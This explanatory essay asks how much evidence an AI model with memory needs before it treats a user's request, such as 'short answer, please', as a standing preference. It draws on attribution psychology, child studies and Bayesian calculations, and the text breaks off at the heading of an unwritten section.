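# How many observations justify an inferred user preference

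## What does it mean for an assistant to over-generalise a preference?

To adapt to their users, chatbots, shopping agents and recommender systems infer what a person likes from what that person types, picks, edits or rejects, often with very little evidence. They over-generalise when they treat a preference as broader or longer-lasting than the evidence supports.

Suppose a user who is cooking asks a chatbot how long to boil an egg and adds "short answer, please". The chatbot replies in one line and saves the note "User prefers short answers." Two weeks later, she asks it to compare two mortgage offers and gets three sentences, because the chatbot has applied a single request about an egg to an unrelated question.

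Until 2024, a chatbot's mistake of this kind usually ended with the conversation. In February of that year, OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) announced a test of memory across conversations, meant to save users from repeating themselves. Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot have since added similar features, according to Hindustan Times' *Your Chatbot Has a Long Memory. That Isn’t Always a Good Thing*. A note from the first week of use can now affect an answer in the second year. Deleting the chat about the egg may not help, because a saved memory is stored separately from the chat it came from and can outlast it, according to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*.

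### From one request to a lasting rule

The chatbot begins with an observation, which is one recorded event that may bear on a preference, such as a request, choice, edit or correction. An observation can mislead because the record leaves out some of the context. For example, the log may show that a user wrote "short answer, please" but not that they were tending a pan of boiling water. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) lists harder cases among the known faults of a Google feature that lets Gemini draw on a user's email, photos and other data. A receipt for heavy-metal concert tickets looks the same whether the buyer loves the music or bought the tickets for a brother's birthday. An order confirmation for a book does not show that the reader returned it the next day.

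An inferred preference is one that a system concludes the user has, though the user never stated it. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a short answer while she is cooking. If she wanted brevity only because her hands were wet, she made a one-off request, which applies only to that task or moment. If she wants brevity whenever she cooks, or whenever she asks anything, she has a standing preference, which holds across future occasions of some kind until it changes. Her request fits all three readings, but a system that records "User prefers short answers" has assumed the broadest one.

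Some designers try to filter out weak evidence before a system stores it as a preference. *MAESTRO* (2026), a conversational agent with a graphical interface, stores only explicit expressions of intent, which it keeps for the session, and does not count selecting an option as a preference. This filters out many accidental clicks, but it would still store a request such as "short answer, please", because that request is explicit. The filter in *MemBubble* (2026), a benchmark of how memory affects the variety of a model's answers, comes closer to solving this problem because its instructions exclude one-off requests for help from clear and stable preferences.

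An assistant can infer a preference carefully and still over-generalise it when storing it. It may conclude that a user likes short answers to quick questions in the kitchen, then shorten this to "likes short answers" to save space. *MemFail* (2026), a stress test of memory systems, counts it as an error when a taste for sushi is stored as a taste for "Asian food". Memory systems also tend to drop the evidence for a claim. *HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a disposition confirmed across many interactions and an incidental observation are stored in the same form, so whatever reads the memory later cannot weigh one against the other. The paper's own system stores the evidence, scope and current status with each claim. In its example, an oat-milk order with the scope "this delivery only" keeps its exact quantity and does not affect later orders.

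The last step is application, when the chatbot retrieves the note and shortens the mortgage comparison. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, distinguishes facts, which an agent reasons over, from preferences, which it applies as standing instructions. This step does damage because the chatbot now treats the egg request, which was evidence about one evening, as a standing instruction.

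An assistant can also fail to apply a well-founded preference. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bother Me Again?*, tested memory for interaction preferences, meaning how a person wants an assistant to behave, including how much it explains. They divide the path differently, with "acquisition" covering everything up to storage and application split into selecting the right setting and then behaving accordingly. They found that an agent's default habits remained hard to override even when the correct preference was available, so a user with a real, well-documented preference for brevity may still get a long answer.

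### What the user said and what the system concluded

"User prefers short answers" looks like a memory when it is stored in a list with memories, even if the system inferred it. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) distinguish memories from inferences. The system first extracts facts the user stated, which they call memories whether the system keeps the user's wording or paraphrases it. It then infers things the user did not say. In their example, a woman asks a chatbot to help with an email requesting sick leave. She has not mentioned her role at work, her relationship with her manager or the state of her health, but a language model can plausibly guess all three.

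The egg case is harder to spot than that one because the conclusion reuses the user's own words. The assistant remembers that "the user asked for a short answer about boiling an egg" and infers that "the user prefers short answers". Changing "asked for" to "prefers" and "answer" to "answers" is a small edit, but it assumes that the user will keep wanting short answers and wants them on other subjects too.

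Labelling stored preferences helps up to a point. *VISAGENT* (2026), a voice-interaction system, separates preferences that users state as generally applicable from choices that recur over several interactions, and both from temporary task context. *MemBubble* marks each memory as direct or inferred. But someone could fairly label the egg note "direct", since the user did ask for a short answer, and miss that how long the preference lasts and how widely it applies are both guesses. A link to the original message would make this clear faster. The research tool that Monteiro and colleagues built provides such links, and one participant objected to a supposed pattern of hers because she had asked only once.

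It can still be reasonable for an assistant to infer a preference. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a 2026 post on ChatGPT's memory, gives the example of a user who mentions living near San Francisco and would want local suggestions. Hardly anyone would want to spell that out. Inference becomes a problem when the assistant applies its conclusion too broadly.

### Too long and too wide

The scope of a preference is the set of situations in which it applies. The egg note is too broad in both scope and time, because it treats a wish about one kind of question on one evening as a wish about all questions, always. These are separate mistakes. If the note read "prefers short answers to cooking questions", its scope might be right, but its duration would still be a guess; perhaps on Sundays she enjoys a long explanation of why eggshells crack. If it read "wants short answers tonight", its duration would be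 modest, but a mortgage question that evening would still get too short an answer. Adding an expiry date therefore fixes the duration but not the scope.

A preference may apply only to certain people or settings, as well as to certain subjects. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how memory biases agents, includes a user who likes to decide quickly once a workable option appears. An assistant over-generalises if it applies that habit to other people or to a decision the user shares with them. Li and colleagues gave four simulated users preferences on 14 attributes, once for work and once for personal life, and the two settings differed in 18 of the 56 cases. They based the users on characters from *The Big Bang Theory* and the American version of *The Office*, and filled gaps in the transcripts themselves, so this proportion is not an estimate for the general population. The difference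 between settings does fit the ordinary experience of wanting a colleague to behave differently from a friend.

### Errors that look the same from outside

A short answer about a mortgage does not reveal what went wrong. The same note, "User prefers short answers", can mislead for several unrelated reasons:

| Error | How the note came to mislead |
|---|---|
| Over-generalisation | The user asked for brevity once, and the evidence never supported a general note. |
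| Over-application | The user really does prefer short answers, but would want detail on a mortgage. |
| Stale memory | The user preferred short answers last year and has since changed her mind. |
| Factual error | Her son typed the request on her account. |

An assistant over-generalises a preference when it applies a correctly recorded preference in a situation where the user would not want it to. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) presents a benchmark of cases where the preference still holds but the circumstances call for setting it aside. In one case, a user who drinks only hand-poured single-origin coffee is at a market counter with just enough credit on a wristband for the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5's reply began "Skip the urn" and recommended putting off the coffee to visit another shop. Hindustan Times reports that a software engineer in Utah had told a chatbot he was trying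 to lose weight, and the chatbot brought this up when he asked for restaurants on a trip where he didn't plan to stick to his diet. Google's engineers call this pattern "tunnel vision", and Venkatachary gives the example of a coffee lover whose Australian itinerary fills up with coffee shops.

Researchers have not settled on terms for this. *RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) used "overgeneralization" for what happens when a user says not to use emojis in emails to the boss and the model changes its behaviour in other writing too. "Over-application" is a better name for this error, because the user stated the scope explicitly and the model misapplied the preference. Over-application is harder to distinguish from over-generalisation when a system stores a preference without its scope. For example, a note that someone likes coffee shops is true, but nobody can tell from it whether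 the system believed the preference extended to every holiday or just didn't consider holidays.

Stale memory differs from over-generalisation because the note was once justified. In another case from Hindustan Times, a user who told a chatbot about marathon training gave good evidence for a preference, which lapsed when the user later tore a knee ligament. Illingworth's (2026) instruction to fetch only peer-reviewed work, described in *Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot*, also made sense until much of the useful material in the field began to appear as preprints and company white papers. Some cases fall between the two. In an example from OpenAI, a user says "I'm in Singapore and need a dinner recommendation for tonight", and ChatGPT still places the user in Singapore after the trip. The memory is stale because the statement was true when the user made it, but the word "tonight"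 showed from the start that the need would not last.

Factual errors are mistakes about who or what an observation concerned. For example, a parent asks about symptoms of attention deficit disorder in a child, and weeks later the chatbot tailors its productivity advice as if the parent had attention difficulties. Clubic's *ChatGPT, Gemini et Claude peuvent se mélanger les pinceaux* retells the case of an Android Authority journalist who ran a fictional stock-market simulation with ChatGPT to see how it would respond. Six months later, the chatbot was still citing the simulation as real in unrelated chats. More observations of the same kind would not necessarily correct either mistake, and might make the false note look better supported.

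### The cost of inferring too little

A chatbot that kept no notes would avoid all these errors, but the cook would then have to type "short answer, please" each time she asked about an egg. Under-generalisation is the failure to carry a preference to new cases in which the user would want it, and memory features exist to prevent it. OpenAI's first test of good memory is that a user should need to tell ChatGPT something only once. Li and colleagues count repeated questions and needless confirmations as a burden even when the assistant finishes the task correctly.

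Current models also under-generalise, sometimes even when they can see the preference. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) tested whether models would extend a preference to a scenario the user hadn't mentioned but where the same underlying reason applied. They rarely did so without a reminder. Adding one helped, but the GPT-5 series still scored lower on the new scenarios with a reminder than on the original ones without it.

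An assistant can under-apply a preference or over-generalise it, and reducing one error tends to increase the other. Stephan and colleagues found that, with the training methods and models of 2024, the better a model followed a piece of feedback where it applied, the more its behaviour also changed where it did not. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2026 when they compared memory systems. Retrieval-based memories did no better than having no memory, while a file-based memory chose the user's preferred settings more accurately but also applied them in the wrong contexts.

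Better information about where a preference applies, however, can reduce over-generalisation without an equal increase in failures to apply the preference where it is relevant. Stephan and colleagues also trained models on examples of where a piece of feedback should and should not apply, which cut over-generalisation by 30% while the models followed the feedback about as well as before.

Forgetting is also easier to notice than over-generalisation. A user knows when she has to repeat herself, but the user with the three-sentence mortgage comparison cannot see the paragraph on early-repayment charges that the chatbot left out, and may well conclude that there was little to say. Illingworth's rule ran for months without an error message, and the only symptom was that colleagues kept sending papers the tool should have found. A company that tunes its assistant by counting complaints will therefore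 probably hear more about forgetting than about over-generalisation, whichever does more harm.

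## Why is a single observation weak evidence of a preference?

An observation is good evidence of a preference only if the preference explains it better than the alternatives do. "Short answer, please" is poor evidence because a person could type it for many reasons, and the chatbot's log would look the same for all of them. The cook with the egg may dislike long answers in general. She may also be in a hurry, passing on someone else's wish, or using a small screen, or she may not care much either way.

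| Explanation | How it produces the request | What would probably happen later |
|---|---|---|
| A lasting taste | She finds long answers tiresome whatever the subject. | She asks for a short answer about the mortgage too. |
| The needs of the moment | The water is boiling and her hands are wet. | She wants detail once she sits down with the mortgage papers. |
| Another person's taste | She is reading the reply aloud to her father, who has no patience for long ones. | She asks for brevity only when he is in the room. |
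| Limited options | Her watch shows three lines at a time. | She asks for full answers on her laptop. |
| Chance | Her keyboard suggested the phrase and she tapped it. | She rarely asks for it again. |

A chatbot that has seen only one message can't distinguish between these explanations, because only her later behaviour can separate them. Several can also be true at once. If she is mildly impatient by nature and has a pan on the boil, she has two reasons to want a short answer, and a system that attributes the request entirely to her character will overestimate how much she cares about brevity.

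Purchases are no easier to interpret than requests. Concert tickets bought for a brother can reflect his taste rather than the buyer's. Venkatachary notes that a shared account can cause the same confusion, since a household that watches YouTube through one login combines everyone's interests in a single history. Gemini also often treats a transaction record as a completed action, so it could recommend the next book in a series to a user who returned the previous one, and a cancelled reservation can mislead it in the same way.

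### Why hundreds of golf photos may not help

Waiting for more observations does not always solve the problem. In *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Woodward (2026) describes a user with hundreds of photos of himself at a golf course. Gemini might infer that he loves golf, but he doesn't, and is only there because he loves his son.

An observation favours one explanation over another only if it is more likely under the first than under the second. Hundreds of photos taken on golf courses are unlikely to be the result of accident, and if they span several summers, a passing need doesn't explain them either. But a man who loves golf and a man who loves his golfing son would both have hundreds of such photos, so the three-hundredth photo distinguishes between those two explanations no better than the first.

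Counting photos also exaggerates the evidence. Forty pictures from one Saturday come from one decision to go to the course, so they are closer to one observation than to forty. A system would learn more by counting outings, and even more by looking for outings where the two explanations predict different things. It could check whether he goes when his son is away, or whether the photos move to the pool if his son gives up golf for swimming. One round played alone on a weekday would be better evidence that he loves golf than another hundred pictures from junior tournaments.

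Suppose someone boils an egg before work every morning and asks a chatbot for a short answer each time. After a month, the chatbot has about twenty requests, all from rushed mornings. They are good evidence of what she wants at weekday breakfasts, but not of what she wants on a Sunday afternoon when she has two mortgage offers to compare.

Woodward's advice to the father is simply to tell Gemini "I don't like golf", although Venkatachary concedes that the model sometimes misses corrections.

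### Kelley's three tests

The social psychologist Harold Kelley proposed an account of how people judge whether someone's action came from the person or from the surroundings. *Kelley's Co-Variation model*, a short course page from the University of Derby, sets out his 1967 version, in which an observer looks at consistency, distinctiveness and consensus. Consistency is high if the person acts this way repeatedly. Distinctiveness is high if they do so only towards this object or in this situation. Consensus is high if other people act the same way.

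All three rest on the principle of covariation, which Kelley developed further in *The processes of causal attribution* (1973). People attribute an effect to whichever possible cause is present when the effect occurs and absent when it doesn't. If a man laughs at only one comedian, the comedian seems to be the cause, but if he laughs at everyone, he is probably easily amused.

For the egg request, the tests become fairly practical questions:

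- **Consistency:** does she ask for a short answer most times she boils an egg? If not, the request probably came from that evening.
- **Distinctiveness:** does she ask for brevity about mortgages and train times as well? If she does, "User prefers short answers" may be about right. If she asks only while cooking, the note should mention cooking.
- **Consensus:** do other people want short answers when they cook? If nearly everyone does, the request reveals something about kitchens and not much about her.

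One message cannot answer the first two questions. According to Saylor Academy's account of the model, covariation requires information from several observations, at different times and in different situations. Consensus is easier for a large provider to assess, because it could check how other people phrase cooking questions before this user sends a message. A request that few others make in the same situation is more informative about the person who makes it. The Derby page illustrates consensus with a hospital patient waiting for mashed potato at lunch. If all the other patients are eating mashed potato too, an observer should consider whether the menu explains the choice before concluding that this patient especially likes it.

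People are bad at using consensus, meaning how others act in the same situation, to explain one person's behavior. In an experiment by Nisbett and Borgida (1975), participants read about a study in which people overheard what seemed to be someone having an epileptic seizure in a nearby room. Participants who knew that most of those people never helped, or helped only after a long delay, were asked why one particular man had not helped. They were as likely to blame his personality as participants who assumed that most people had rushed to help. A designer who reads a log and thinks "this user likes short answers" may be making the same mistake if half the users in the same situation ask for short answers.

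Kelley's tests are also limited because they can only sort the explanations an observer has already thought of. In the golf photos example, the father goes to the golf course often, so consistency is high. He may have no photos from tennis courts or football grounds, so distinctiveness is high. Most people do not spend their weekends at a golf course, so consensus is low. These results suggest that he particularly loves golf, but he goes because of his son, who was there every time and whom nobody considered as a possible cause. Comparing the father with other parents of young golfers would have revealed the real reason.

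### What else was in the box

Apart from preference, limited options are perhaps the easiest explanation for a choice to overlook, because a log usually records what a person chose but often omits what else was available. A traveller who books an aisle seat may like aisle seats, or may have found every window seat taken.

Young children consider what else was available when they infer a preference from someone's choices. In *Young children use statistical sampling to infer the preferences of others*, Kushnir, Xu and Wellman (2010) showed three- and four-year-olds a box of toys and a squirrel puppet. The puppet looked into the box and took out five toys of one kind, such as red discs. Red discs made up all of the toys in the box for some children, half for others, and only 18% for a third group, with blue plastic flowers making up the rest. The experimenter then put a red disc, a blue flower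 and an unfamiliar yellow cylinder in front of the child and asked for the one Squirrel liked. Each child did this twice, with different objects the second time.

*The Child as Econometrician*, a later paper that models the children's reasoning, reports that children picked the puppet's toy an average of 0.96 times out of two when the box held only that toy, 1.29 times when it made up half the box and 1.67 times when it was scarce. Random guessing among three toys would give 0.67.

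The puppet did exactly the same thing in all three conditions, so the children must have been responding to the mix of toys in the box. They were right to, because the mix determines how likely the puppet's draws were by chance. Someone who draws five toys blind from a large box will get five red discs every time if the box holds only red discs, about once in 32 tries if half the toys are red discs, and only about once in 5,300 if 18% are. In the 18% case, a liking for red discs explains the puppet's behaviour much better than chance does. A single red disc would have been much weaker evidence, since almost one in five blind draws from that box would produce one.

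Toddlers between 18 and 24 months old passed a similar test, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Preschoolers Use Statistics to Understand Others*. They watched an adult choose five toys of one kind from a box where that kind made up either 18% or 82% of the toys. The adult played happily with the toys in both cases, but the toddlers inferred a preference only when that kind was scarce. An assistant that treats every purchase as a sign of enthusiasm ignores what else was in stock, which is the kind of information the toddlers used.

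Diesendruck, Salzer and colleagues found in *When Choices Are Not Personal* that preschoolers took one person's selections as a sign of only that person's taste, but that this changed when two people made the same selection. This is close to Kelley's consensus test.

### When one case is enough

A single observation can sometimes be strong evidence. In 1843, the philosopher John Stuart Mill asked why one instance is sometimes enough to settle a general claim, while in other cases thousands of agreeing instances barely support one. Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues (1983) argue in *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning* that much of the answer is how much people expect things of a given kind to vary.

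In one study, 46 psychology students at the University of Michigan imagined exploring a little-known island and coming across a new bird called the shreeble, a man from a people called the Barratos, and a rare element called floridium. Each student learned about one, three or 20 examples of a kind, all with the same property, and estimated what percentage of the whole kind shared it. After one piece of floridium that conducted electricity, the most common estimate was that 100% of floridium would conduct. The most common estimate for skin colour was also 100% after one brown-skinned Barratos man. Students who learned about 20 obese Barratos men or 20 blue shreebles gave lower estimates for those properties than students gave for conductivity after one piece of floridium.

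The students' reasons matched their estimates. For floridium's conductivity, 31 of the 46 said in some form that an element is uniform. For obesity, 31 of the 46 said that people differ. Extra examples clearly changed the estimates for obesity, where students expected variety, but had little effect for floridium, where one example had been enough. For the colour of shreebles, the effect of extra examples was too small to be statistically reliable.

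Some facts about a user stay the same from one occasion to the next. A peanut allergy is one, so an assistant should act on the first mention of it. Other preferences vary more. How long an answer a user wants, for example, depends on the subject, the hour and what the user is doing. A system should therefore estimate how much a given kind of preference usually varies between occasions before counting its observations.

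It is hard to judge from the outside how much people's behaviour varies. Nisbett and colleagues describe an experiment by Quattrone and Jones (1980), who showed students at Princeton and Rutgers a video of one man making a choice, such as whether to wait alone or with others, and asked how 100 men in the same study had chosen. Students generalised more from that one man when they believed he attended the other university. They knew how varied their own classmates were and found it easier to imagine the others as all alike. When Nisbett's team repeated the comparison with Michigan and Ohio State, the difference was about as large but only marginally significant, so it deserves some caution. An assistant with one conversation on record is in an even worse position than those students. A user who cooks knows that her evenings differ, but the assistant has a record of only one evening and nothing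 to suggest that the others are different.

People also tend to treat a small sample as if it were representative. In another experiment by Nisbett and colleagues, 157 students advised David, a school-leaver choosing between two colleges. His friends at the first college liked it, and his friends at the second had many complaints. David then spent a day at each and had the opposite impression. Although his friends knew the colleges far better, 74% of the students told him to go by his one-day visits. For a second group, the story added that David had picked his classes and activities at random by dropping a pencil on a list. This made his sample less likely to be biased, but only 56% told him to rely on it, because the mention of chance had reminded them how little one day can reveal.

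One of the researchers admits to a similar error. He long believed that people exaggerated how much it rains in England, because he had once spent ten days in London and it drizzled only twice. Perhaps storing a preference as "inferred from one message" would give a person or model reading it later some of the doubt that David's pencil did, though these experiments did not test that.

### Asking the same person twice

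Asking people directly removes much of the guesswork in inferring a preference from behaviour, but people do not always answer the same question the same way. Recommender systems ask people to rate films and other items, so researchers can test this by asking for the same rating again.

Amatriain, Pujol and colleagues (2009), in *Rate it again*, start from the finding that users rate inconsistently, which adds a "non-negligible" amount of natural noise to their ratings and makes recommendations less accurate. They propose having users rate items again and using the second ratings to reduce the noise in the first. In a companion paper from the same year, *I Like It... I Like It Not*, Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver set out to measure this noise. A viewer may give a film four stars on Friday and three on Monday without having changed her mind about it, perhaps because she was in a better mood on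 Friday or had just watched a worse film.

Repetition can solve this problem. If moods push ratings up on some days and down on others, the average of several ratings will be closer to the viewer's settled opinion than any one of them. The golf photos were different because the son was there every time, so his influence never averaged out.

Asking for more ratings doesn't remove some errors, because the system can influence the answers. *Is seeing believing?* (Cosley, Lam and colleagues, 2003) examined how a recommender's interface affects users' opinions. Users rated fairly consistently when the rating scale changed, but their ratings moved towards whatever prediction the system showed them. If the system shows its prediction each time it asks, every new rating is biased in the same direction, and a wrong prediction looks better supported. A chatbot could reinforce its own mistakes in a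 similar way. Once it has stored "User prefers short answers", it gives short answers, so the user no longer has any reason to ask for them, and the chatbot may take her silence as agreement.

### Does the preference exist before the question?

A more fundamental reason to distrust a single observation is that the cook may have had no preference about the length of answers before she typed her request. Everything above assumes that she has one and that the difficulty is finding out what it is. *The construction of preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews two decades of research suggesting that people often form a preference when someone asks for it.

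The main evidence comes from preference reversals. In the classic demonstration, people choose between a bet that will probably win a small prize and a long shot at a large one. Many choose the safer bet, but when the experimenter asks them to price each bet, many of the same people put a higher price on the long shot. Choosing and pricing give different orders, even though both are meant to show which bet someone values more. Slovic asks how anyone can define preferences, and in what sense they exist, if the order depends on the method. This matters for a chatbot that shows two replies side by side and asks which is better, because the user might have been content with either one on its own.

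Such preferences can also fade quickly. Simon and colleagues (2008) studied how people's preferences shift while they are making a decision. The preferences were back to baseline after one week in the first experiment and within 15 minutes in the second. The researchers concluded that people construct preferences to serve the decision at hand and are not bound by them in later decisions. If that is common, a system that turns one choice into a standing rule may be storing a preference that the user lost within the same session.

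Simonson, in *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow?*, agrees that constructing preferences often plays an important role in choice, but argues that much of the evidence for it reflects how hard people find it to judge absolute values. Shoppers learn little from the word "medium" on a pillow without a soft one and a firm one to compare it with, so they rely on whatever comparison the shop provides. Simonson believes that people also have more stable, inherent preferences, which can exist even for things nobody has made yet, and that these matter most when people actually experience the object.

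In reply, *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008) objects that the notion of an "inherent" preference is unclear, and adds that constructed preferences can still be stable. Someone who constructs the same preference from the same materials each time will look, to an observer, just like someone who has always had it. The disagreement therefore matters less for an assistant, which mainly needs to know whether a preference will still be there next week. *The Synthesis of Preference*, another response to Simonson, notes that most studies in this tradition do not check whether their effects persist over time, so Simon's experiments are more useful here than most.

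Simonson's point about experience suggests that people's reactions after trying something are better evidence of their preferences than choices they made beforehand. The earlier choices depend heavily on how the options were presented, while the later reactions are based on the thing itself. If the cook reads three sentences about two mortgage offers and immediately asks about early-repayment charges, her question is better evidence of how much detail she wants on mortgages than anything she typed while the egg was boiling.

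## How many observations make a preference probable enough to act on?

Three or four requests for a short answer can be enough for an assistant to treat brevity as a standing preference, provided that they come from separate occasions and a mistake would do the user little harm. Under other assumptions, one request is enough, 25 are needed, or no number is sufficient. Choosing the figures is harder than the calculation itself, which is mostly multiplication.

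### Updating the odds

The calculation starts from a prior probability, which is how likely the preference is before the user has done anything. Suppose one user in ten has a standing preference for short answers. When the cook with the egg first opens the chatbot, the prior probability that she has this preference is 10%. The next step is easier with odds, which are 1 to 9 because there are nine users without the preference for every one with it.

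A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favours one explanation over another. Suppose, using made-up figures, that people with a standing preference for short answers ask for one 90% of the time, and that everyone else does so 30% of the time, for example because they are in a hurry. Someone with the preference is then three times as likely to ask for a short answer as someone without it, so the request has a likelihood ratio of 3.

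Bayes' rule combines the two numbers. In its odds form, it is a single multiplication:

odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

One request turns odds of 1 to 9 into 3 to 9. The probability is the first number divided by the sum of both, which is 3/12, or 25%. Each further request also triples the odds.

| Requests | Odds | Probability of a standing preference |
|---|---|---|
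| 0 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| 1 | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| 2 | 9 to 9 | 50% |
| 3 | 27 to 9 | 75% |
| 4 | 81 to 9 | 90% |

Counting people gives the same result. Out of 100 new users, ten have the preference, and nine of those ask for a short answer. The other 90 don't have it, but 27 of them ask anyway. So 36 people ask, and only nine of them have the preference. A chatbot that stores "User prefers short answers" after one request would be wrong about three in four of the users who ask.

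An explicit "always" is much stronger evidence than an ordinary request. Suppose that one in five people with the preference would say "always keep it short", but only one in 500 people without it would. The likelihood ratio is then 100, so the odds rise from 1:9 to 100:9 and the probability reaches about 92%. That is slightly more than four ordinary requests would achieve. The remaining 8% represents people who say "always" but mean only for the current task, such as finishing a recipe.

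Researchers use the same procedure as a standard for judging language models. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026) describes an ideal assistant that recommends one of three flights, observes which one the user likes best and updates its beliefs, which become its prior for the next round. The user's underlying preference stays constant throughout the task. Outside the laboratory, preferences may change, which would make a request from last year weaker evidence of what the user wants today than the multiplication implies.

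### When the preference is a matter of degree

The yes-or-no model used so far assumes that every user asks for brevity either 90% or 30% of the time, but real people could fall anywhere in between. A sliding-scale model treats the cook's rate, the share of occasions on which she wants a short answer, as an unknown number between 0 and 100%. It starts with a uniform prior, in which every rate is equally likely. A designer might then ask how likely her rate is to exceed 80%.

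If she asks for a short answer on every one of n occasions, that probability is:

1 − 0.8ⁿ⁺¹

The formula comes from weighting each possible rate p by pⁿ, the probability that a user with that rate makes the request n times in a row. Rates below 80% account for 0.8ⁿ⁺¹ of the total weight, and rates above 80% account for the rest.

| Requests on n occasions out of n | Probability that her rate exceeds 80% |
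|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 36% |
| 2 | 49% |
| 3 | 59% |
| 4 | 67% |
| 10 | 91% |

Four requests therefore give a probability of 90% in the yes-or-no model but only 67% on the sliding scale, which needs ten to pass 90%. The gap comes from the alternatives each model allows, not from the starting points, since the sliding scale starts higher, at 20%. In the yes-or-no model, the only alternative is a user who asks for short answers 30% of the time, and a run of requests from her quickly becomes unlikely as it gets longer. On the sliding scale, the alternatives include a user who wants short answers 75% of the time, and she would produce such a run almost as easily as a user at 85%.

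The likelihood ratio falls with each request for brevity. The first request multiplies the odds of a rate above 80% by 2.25, the second by about 1.7 and the tenth by less than 1.3. Early requests rule out users who seldom want brevity. That leaves users just under the 80% line, and distinguishing them from users just over it takes a lot of evidence.

Both counts are correct, because they answer different questions. To predict whether the cook will want a short answer next time, the designer can use the sliding scale, which gives a probability of (n+1)/(n+2), or 67% after one request and 80% after three. These figures are generous because the uniform prior starts at 50% before her first request, on the assumption that people who always want brevity are as common as people who never do. A provider with any data on its users would probably start lower.

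### Ten requests in one evening

A designer can multiply likelihood ratios only if the observations are independent once the preference is known. If the designer already knows whether the cook has a standing preference, the cook's first request should add no information about her second. *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) states this assumption explicitly for a system that learns people's trade-offs from their choices.

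Ten requests in one evening break it. If her hands are wet for the first question, they are probably wet for the other nine, so the requests share a cause that has nothing to do with her lasting tastes. Survey statisticians face a similar problem when they interview several members of one household, and they correct for it with a formula for the effective number of observations:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

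Here r is the correlation between observations from the same group. It is 0 if the observations are independent and 1 if they all repeat the first. With a correlation of 0.5, ten requests count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8 independent ones. More requests would barely help, because the result can never exceed 1/r, which is 2 in this case. Even a thousand requests in one evening would count for less than two from separate days.

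The yes-or-no model puts the probability of a standing preference at 99.98% if a chatbot treats the ten requests as independent, but at about 45% if it counts them as 1.8 requests. The correction is rough, since statisticians devised it for survey averages and not for likelihood ratios, but it shows how much treating repeated requests as independent can inflate confidence. Under the same correction, with a correlation of 0.9, the father's forty golf photos from one Saturday count as about 1.1 observations.

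A provider could estimate r from its other users by measuring how much more alike one person's requests are within a session than across sessions. Without such data, it can count each session as one observation, which is equivalent to setting r to 1. This still overstates the evidence when the sessions share a cause, as with the month of rushed weekday breakfasts.

### One occasion without a request

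Suppose the cook has asked for short answers three times, then asks about pensions without mentioning length. Someone with the standing preference omits the request on 10% of occasions, and someone without it on 70%. The likelihood ratio is 10/70, or 1/7, so the odds fall from 3:1 to 3:7, and the probability drops from 75% to 30%. If she had made four requests first, it would drop from 90% to 56%.

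In this model, people with the preference ask for brevity so consistently that one contrary event undoes nearly two requests. If they asked for it on 70% of occasions, and everyone else still asked on 30%, a contrary event would cancel exactly one request. A designer who defines a standing preference strictly should therefore expect to drop it quickly when contrary events occur.

On the sliding scale, if a user makes a request on ten out of ten occasions, there is a 91% probability that she wants it more than 80% of the time. If she doesn't make the request on the next occasion, the probability falls to 73%, and she would then have to make it six more times in a row to bring the probability back above 90%.

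The calculation works only if the system also records the occasions when the user made no request. Suppose she asks for a short answer on four occasions out of ten. A memory that keeps only the requests contains four observations, all supporting the preference, and the yes-or-no model gives the preference a probability of 90%. When the other six occasions are included, the probability is about one in 13,000. Any system that stores users' requests but not the occasions when they could have asked and didn't will make this error constantly.

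A user's silence counts as evidence against a preference for short answers only while the assistant is still giving answers of normal length. A request for more detail counts as evidence against that preference even after the assistant has started shortening its answers.

### How probable is probable enough?

Whether 75% is enough depends on what a correct guess gains and what a wrong one loses. Let p be the probability that the preference is real. Let B be the benefit to the user if the assistant acts on a real preference, and C the cost to her if it acts on a preference she doesn't have, both compared with leaving the answer at its usual length. The expected gain from acting is:

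p × B − (1 − p) × C

This is positive, and acting is justified, when p is greater than C/(B + C). Equivalently, the odds in favour must exceed C/B.

If a mistake does twice as much harm as a success does good, the threshold for acting is 2/3, or 67%. Two requests make the preference only 50% probable and three make it 75% probable, so the assistant needs three. If a mistake does six times as much harm, the threshold is 6/7, or 86%, and the assistant needs a fourth request. If it does 20 times as much harm, the threshold is 95%, and even an explicit "always" falls short unless the user also makes one ordinary request.

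The harm from wrongly acting on a preference depends on the action, so the same evidence can justify one use of the preference and not another. If an answer about eggs is too short, the cook has to ask a follow-up question, but an answer about mortgages that is too short may leave her with an early-repayment charge she never read about. With three requests on record, the assistant could reasonably shorten the first answer and keep the second at full length.

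At the other extreme, a mistake might do only a tenth as much harm as a success does good, as when an assistant changes the order of a list. The threshold is then 9%, and the 10% prior exceeds it before the user has done anything. An assistant that acts on the prior alone has chosen a sensible default without inferring anything about the user, so it shouldn't save the default as a fact about her.

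The formula compares acting with not acting but omits asking the user, which can be better than either when the question takes little effort to answer.

Using a threshold also requires a real probability, which many systems don't produce. *Confidence Calibration for Recommender Systems and Its Applications* (Kweon, 2024) explains that a recommender's ranking score is usually an unbounded number used only to sort items. One user might have a 30% chance of liking the third item on their list, while another has a 90% chance of liking the third item on theirs. Comparing such scores with a 67% threshold would be meaningless. Kweon calibrates the scores, converting them into probabilities that match how often users actually like the items, without changing the order of the list. A system can then calculate the expected benefit to each user and decide how many items to show, so one person may get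 a longer list than another.

Asking a language model how sure it is may not help much. Arcanjo's team asked a model to estimate trade-offs, such as how much a traveller would pay to save an hour, and to give a plausible range for each. In tests on Swiss travel data, they had to make those ranges about 16 times as wide before a system using them learned as quickly as one with a fixed range. The estimates were about travel, not chat habits, but a designer should still check a model's stated confidence against outcomes before comparing it with a threshold.

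### Learning from other users

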